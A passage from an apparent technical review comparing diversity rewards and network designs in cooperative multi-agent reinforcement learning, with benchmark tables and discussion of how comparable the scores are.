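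| Football, four attackers | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Football, counter-attack | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Mean of all sixteen tasks | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

On average, the three older rewards scored barely higher than QMIX. EOI beat it on eight tasks, SCDS on nine and PMIC on six. MAPPO, which has no diversity reward, averaged 0.48, more than any of them. Scores varied widely between tasks, particularly for SCDS, which nearly tripled QMIX's score on the counter-attack but scored zero on the StarCraft map "3s5z_vs_3s6z". EOI, by contrast, scored 0.07 on the counter-attack and 0.42 on the StarCraft map.

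These figures provide little evidence about CDS itself, because SCDS lacks the agent-specific layers of CDS and the penalty on them. The football results also conflict on whether the bonus helps a fully shared network. On the counter-attack, Li and colleagues found that the bonus with full sharing made the team worse than plain QPLEX, while Li and Zhu's shared version did much better than QMIX. Differences in the underlying algorithms or settings may explain the conflict.

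Li and Zhu also had an interest in the outcome, since they were proposing TEE. They used the same network structure and consistent settings for all methods and trained each for five million steps. Consistent settings are fair in one sense, but they can penalise methods whose bonus needs a different weight on each map. For example, Li and colleagues had reduced the weight of the CDS bonus to 0.03 for "3s5z_vs_3s6z", less than a third of its weight on "corridor".

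### A benchmark by researchers without a competing method

In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested eleven existing algorithms on cooperative tasks with no opponents. They left out StarCraft and football because they suspected that researchers had fitted their methods too closely to those games. They trained each algorithm five times per task and scored it by the average return of the best policy found near the end of training. Training lasted 5 million to 100 million steps, depending on the task.

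The fairest comparison is between each reward and the algorithm it extends. In this benchmark, CDS extends QPLEX, and EOI extends MAA2C, an actor-critic method in which a central critic helps train the agents' policies.

| Task | QPLEX | CDS | MAA2C | EOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 3 agents | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 12×12 grid, 2 agents | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
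| Foraging, 20×20 grid, 5 agents | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 agents | 0.61 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 6.58 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 agents | 11.73 | 27.37 | 6.87 | 12.09 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 agents | 0.94 | 4.11 | 1.38 | 0.17 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −767 | −809 | −1,190 | −1,963 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −1,801 | −1,642 | −2,313 | −5,817 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −13,260 | −6,251 | −5,962 | −13,211 |
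| Overcooked, asymmetric kitchen | 0 | 70 | 488 | 2 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −652 | −1,926 | −282 | −3,051 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −5,184 | −8,068 | −547 | −9,221 |

Across all 21 tasks, CDS scored higher than QPLEX on eight, lower on nine and the same on four. EOI scored higher than MAA2C on three and lower on seventeen. Some of these gaps are within the noise because a few runs succeeded while others failed completely. In the asymmetric kitchen, for example, the confidence interval for CDS spans 0 to 140.

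Some of the results fit what the tasks require. In foraging, several agents have to stand next to the same food and collect it together, so a bonus for being distinguishable could pull them apart. In the warehouse, robots deliver shelves separately, and both bonuses helped when the warehouse was tiny. But in Spread, EOI did worse than MAA2C with every team size, even though each agent should cover a different landmark, which seems ideal for an identity bonus. CDS was slightly behind QPLEX in Spread with four agents and ahead with five. Its large lead with eight was due in large part to QPLEX's poor and very erratic results.

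Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that EOI's emphasis on individuality hinders close coordination, and that CDS does better because its agents also share useful experience. EOI may also have done poorly because the benchmark used shared policy weights for every method except HAPPO, whereas Jiang and Lu had tested EOI with separate networks.

The size of the task's reward could also matter. The researchers used the settings that each method's authors recommend for difficult tasks, and did no extensive tuning because early tests showed no significant differences. Li and colleagues gave the CDS bonus a weight of 0.1 in football, where winning earned 100, but collecting all the food in foraging earns only 1.0. At the same weight, a bonus of one nat per step would equal that entire reward after ten steps, which could help explain the zero on the 8×8 grid.

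The bonuses also take time to compute. On Spread, training took an average of 105 hours for CDS and 21 for QPLEX. In the warehouse, it took 42 hours for EOI and 9 for MAA2C. However, CDS trained faster than QPLEX in Overcooked.

### Which scores are comparable

StarCraft win rates from different papers cannot be combined into a single ranking. Both *R3DM* and Li and Zhu warn that results from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Training length and tuning also vary. The original tests of CDS and R3DM adjusted the bonus weights by map, but Li and Zhu did not tune each method separately. Given these differences, the zero win rate for SCDS on "3s5z_vs_3s6z" does not refute the good result that Li and colleagues reported for CDS there.

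Comparisons within one paper are safer if they use the same underlying algorithm. Switching between QPLEX and QMIX can change the score by more than adding a bonus does. In the tiny warehouse with four agents, QPLEX scored 11.73 and QMIX 0.00, so part of any advantage CDS has over QMIX there comes from QPLEX rather than the bonus.

### Different behaviour without a diversity reward

The warehouse results also show that agents can do well without a diversity bonus. HAPPO gives each agent its own policy and updates the policies one after another, using only the task's reward. It scored 24.07 in the tiny warehouse with four agents, close to CDS's 27.37, and 9.69 in the small one, more than twice CDS's score.

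HyperMARL, from Tessera and colleagues, tries to get similar results while keeping one shared network. The shared network is a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of another network. It turns each agent's own learned vector into the weights of that agent's policy, which receives only observations.

This reduces the conflict between gradients that arises when one network receives both the observation and the agent's index. If ψ denotes the hypernetwork's weights, the direction of each update is

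Σ J_i Z_i,

where the sum runs over the agents. Z_i is the change that would improve agent i's policy weights, averaged over everything the agent observed, and J_i describes how those weights depend on ψ. J_i depends on the agent's vector but not on its observations. The algorithm can therefore average out the noise in each agent's experience before combining the agents' updates.

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL on 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents, using at least five training runs for each. In Dispersion, where four agents must behave differently, shared networks performed poorly, while HyperMARL matched separate networks in reward and SND. It also learned to control a simulated humanoid divided among 17 agents, beating the shared version of MAPPO and matching methods with separate policies. On SMAX, a StarCraft-like benchmark where agents do best by acting alike, its final win rates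 were comparable to those of ordinary shared networks.

In navigation, HyperMARL matched or outperformed most alternatives, including DiCo, whether the agents had the same goals or different ones. The comparison with DiCo is less informative for teams of more than two agents, because the researchers had trouble finding good diversity targets for them.

The agents' learned vectors give some evidence that the method adjusts to the task. The vectors start at right angles, with a cosine distance of 1. After four agents were trained to reach the same goal, the average distance was 0.882, while with different goals it was 1.010. The reward did not specify whether the agents should differ. When the researchers also fed observations into the hypernetwork, which brings back the mixing of observation and identity, performance fell in Dispersion and the humanoid task.

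Kim and colleagues' method, Prism, also changes the network and leaves the reward unchanged. It splits each weight matrix into directions that all agents share and a strength for each direction. Each agent reduces some of these strengths, or sets them to zero, in its own way. An extra training term encourages agents to use different directions, but agents with different weights may still act alike. Kim and colleagues set this term's coefficient to 5.0 in foraging and SMACv2, where agents mostly do well by acting alike, and to only 0.1 for simulated robots whose parts need different policies. Prism was competitive in all three settings.

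Methods like these avoid the choice Büchi and colleagues describe between diversity rewards, which don't guarantee how different the agents end up, and constraints, which need a target set in advance. But neither HyperMARL nor Prism was tested against CDS or EOI, and neither gives agents a reason to explore. Both make different behaviour easier to learn once the task's reward favours it, which may not help a team that hasn't earned any reward yet. Removing only the bonus from CDS lowered performance on the football counter-attack, so a network capable of different behaviour was not enough there.
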